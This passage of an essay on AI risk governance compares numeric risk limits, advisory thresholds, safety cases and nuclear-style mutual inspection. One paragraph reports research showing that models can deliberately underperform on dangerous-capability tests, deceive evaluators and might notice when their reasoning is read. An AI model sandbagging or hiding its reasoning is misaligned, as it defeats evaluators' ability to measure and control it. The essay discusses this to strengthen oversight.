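A company's choice of any two of the risk tolerance, the test score and the strength of the safeguards determines the third. The link between them depends on expert judgment, and Campos and colleagues call their example fictional.

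Both figures are high by the standards of older industries, although they cover less severe harm. A 10 per cent chance each year means a 65 per cent chance over ten years. If five developers each had a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing $500 million in damage, and these risks were independent, the chance of at least one such event in ten years would be about 39 per cent. Confirming even the 10 per cent limit from experience would take about 30 years without an attack.

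Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, propose thresholds that a company could test sooner. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, they would treat a model as intolerable if it raised the probability that an attempted chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack succeeds by 25 percentage points or more. They would apply the same figure to the accuracy of an attack plan. A third threshold covers a model that moves a novice halfway to expert level, if that is a gain of at least 10 points. They set this threshold below expert level to leave a margin of safety.

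Companies already run the kind of trial this needs. One group of volunteers plans an imaginary attack using only a search engine, another group uses the model as well, and experts grade the plans. But with 30 people in each group, the margin of error can be as large as 25 points, the same size as the threshold. Raman and colleagues suggest that a developer might have to show that even the top of the error range is below the threshold. Such a trial could then fail even if it found a gain of only 5 points, and the developer would need to recruit more people.

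The larger weakness is that a threshold of 25 percentage points allows a lot of harm when attackers would otherwise usually fail. Suppose ten groups a year attempt an attack and each has a 1 per cent chance of success. A model that raised the chance to 25 per cent would stay under the threshold, because the rise is only 24 points, yet the expected number of successful attacks would rise from 0.1 to 2.5 a year. The threshold is also the same for a chemical attack that kills ten people and for a pandemic. A limit on the final chance of success, set lower for deadlier weapons, would address both problems.

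### Three views on using numbers

Campos and colleagues argue that AI companies should set numeric limits on risk now. In their view, a company that states no risk tolerance still has one, implied by its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot tell what it is. Without a fixed limit, risk can keep rising as models improve and safeguards fall behind. A company that cannot quantify the severity of a harm should still describe a scenario and state the probability it would tolerate. Raman and colleagues similarly want thresholds that are "good, not perfect", because waiting for reliable data could mean waiting until a disaster happens.

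Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates should inform decisions without settling them, because they consider present estimates too unreliable for a strict rule. The NRC uses its safety goals in a similar way. When an estimate crosses the threshold, an AI company might have to tell its board or a regulator who can veto the release, or pay for deeper tests by outsiders. A company could also have several thresholds, each with a stronger response. If the estimates improve, they should count for more.

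One option is to rely on engineering rules, safety cases and inspection, as aviation regulators already do for software. The closest equivalent for AI is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument a developer can use: the model lacks the dangerous ability, the safeguards would stop it from doing harm, or it is unlikely to attempt harm. Supporters like this approach because the developer has to show that a model is safe before release. Raman and colleagues also recommend safety cases, but alongside thresholds set by governments.

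### Where AI strains each view

An airliner's design stays much the same for decades, while AI developers change their models every few months. A limit on harm still applies when a model changes, whereas a rule that requires a particular filter may soon be out of date. But the risk must be estimated again for each new version. Campos and colleagues propose that companies do most of the risk modelling before training starts, which leaves mainly the tests for later. Engineering rules can also stay current if they govern the process, for example by requiring companies to repeat the tests after every update. Yet seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored got 10 per cent or less for saying how often they test. One exception, Naver, tests every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold.

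Nearly every path to a large radioactive release from a reactor passes through core damage, so engineers can use core damage as a proxy for harm to the public. AI has no agreed sequence of this kind. This is a bigger problem for numeric limits than for estimates that only inform a decision. A company cannot show that its total risk is below a limit if it has identified only some of the ways a disaster could happen, but an incomplete estimate may still show which safeguard helps most. Even for well-studied dangers, estimates can span a wide range. Raman and colleagues cite an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that laboratory accidents could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, and critics disputed even that estimate.

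A developer can avoid the problem in a safety case while its model is weak. If the model cannot help with any step of making a weapon, nobody needs to list what criminals would do with its help. Once the model can help, the developer must argue that safeguards or the model's own dispositions will prevent harm. Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that nobody had shown a method that could give strong assurance of this for large language models. In the December scoring, the median for such methods was 6 per cent, the lowest in its category.

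Another difficulty is that AI models have many uses. A hydraulic pump has one job, but a model that explains chemistry helps both students and poisoners. A limit on harm doesn't determine which useful abilities a company should give up to meet it. Campos and colleagues treat the risk tolerance as a budget, so a company that wants a strong programming model can allocate more of it to the risk of cyberattacks and less to other dangers. This is sensible within one company, but it lets the company decide who bears the risk.

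Safety cases are also harder to write when nobody knows what the product will be used for. Ziosi and colleagues point out that other businesses modify frontier models and build them into their own products, which blurs the line between developer and user. Raman and colleagues suggest that regulators could ban models from uses such as health care or lending where risk estimates are too uncertain. Such a ban would work on users who follow the law, such as hospitals, but would not stop terrorists.

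In principle, a binding limit offers the most protection against global harm, because the people at risk include billions who have no say in a release and may benefit little from it. A number that only informs the decision protects them less if the company making the decision also profits from the release. Engineering rules also leave a gap, because a developer could follow every one and still leave a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, with no standard for judging whether that was too high.

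For deliberate attacks, inspection has an advantage over a yearly limit, because testers can play the attacker without estimating how many real attackers exist, while a yearly limit requires that estimate. The Berkeley threshold also avoids the estimate, because it assumes that somebody attempts the attack.

A model may also deceive its testers. A jet engine doesn't perform differently because it is being tested, but researchers have shown that some models can deliberately underperform in tests of dangerous abilities. Raman and colleagues would therefore treat any model that can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators as intolerable, whatever else it can do. They also warn against relying on a model's written reasoning to catch deception, since a more capable model might detect that people read it. Numeric limits, advisory thresholds and safety cases all depend on solving this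 problem, because a company could pass any of them when it should fail if the tests understate its model's dangerous abilities.

### Who should choose the number

None of the twelve companies documents how it chose its risk tolerance, and almost all scored zero for seeking outside advice on it. Chemical companies set their own targets too, but under a general legal duty to protect workers and neighbours, which a regulator enforces.

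AI companies can also change their thresholds when these become inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft policy contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded them, and the final policy in August left the thresholds out. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if a competitor had already developed the same dangerous ability without equivalent safeguards. This is a form of the marginal risk argument.

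Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set risk thresholds. Campos and colleagues agree, and want a democratic process to set the risk tolerance. Raman and colleagues cite a survey in which between 51 and 78 per cent of AI experts wanted third parties to set such thresholds. Almost 97 per cent thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment when a model crossed one.

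Campos and colleagues point to aviation as the model, where the FAA, not the manufacturer, sets the risk target. But they treat one in a billion per flight hour as a limit on all catastrophic accidents, whereas the FAA applies it to each failure condition separately. A regulator that copied the number for AI would first have to decide whether it applied to each kind of failure or to all of them combined.

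Regulators have weaknesses too. Companies hold most of the evidence, and no national agency can represent everyone a global disaster would affect. Raman and colleagues note that damage a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic for a poorer one. These weaknesses give a regulator good reason to consult widely and demand data from companies, but they do little to justify letting a company set the target when it gains from a lenient one. An AI regulator could also start with a provisional target for a trial period, as the NRC did.

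Until a government acts, Campos and colleagues want each developer to publish its risk tolerance, consult the public about it and justify any large departure from what other industries accept. People could then see and criticise the companies' choices, though this would not make those choices legitimate.

### Could AI companies inspect one another?

American nuclear operators have inspected each other since the accident at Three Mile Island. In 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after a presidential commission urged the industry to set and enforce its own standards. Teams that include staff from other operators visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The reports are confidential, but the companies' chief executives learn how their plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

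A body like INPO could do a lot for AI. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted the best practice among its rivals on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Inspectors who moved between companies could spread those practices. The gain would be largest in governance, where the best combined score is 75 per cent and the median is 20, and smallest in analysing and evaluating risk, where the best combined score is only 39 per cent. Companies cannot learn from each other how to set a numeric tolerance if none of them has one. INPO does not set one either, since it judges plants against standards of good operation.

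Mutual inspection could also make outside checks more independent. Ziosi and colleagues describe supposedly external AI assessments in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. None of the twelve companies promises not to interfere with outside findings. If all developers paid into a common fund and the joint body assigned the inspectors, no single company could choose a friendly inspector.

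The conditions that made INPO work are only partly present in AI. In 1979 most American utilities were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they could share problems freely. AI companies compete fiercely and would hesitate to let a rival's engineers examine an unreleased model. Permanent inspectors bound by strict confidentiality would reduce this reluctance. An agreement among rivals to delay risky models might also conflict with competition law unless governments allowed it.

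Nuclear operators also knew that an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, and American law makes them share the cost of a very large accident. AI companies have some of the same interest in each other's safety, since a disaster caused by one company would probably bring strict rules for all of them. But each also stands to gain a lot from being first, and they have no comparable system of shared liability.

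Membership is another problem. Every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, but when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment, six companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not done so. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework. International inspection is still possible. In 1989, after the Chernobyl accident, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War founded a world association that reviews plants in many countries.

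INPO has also always had a regulator behind it. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board how badly the company had responded, and the company's top executives soon left. An AI inspection body without a regulator could publish its criticism or expel a member, but a company with the leading model might accept either.
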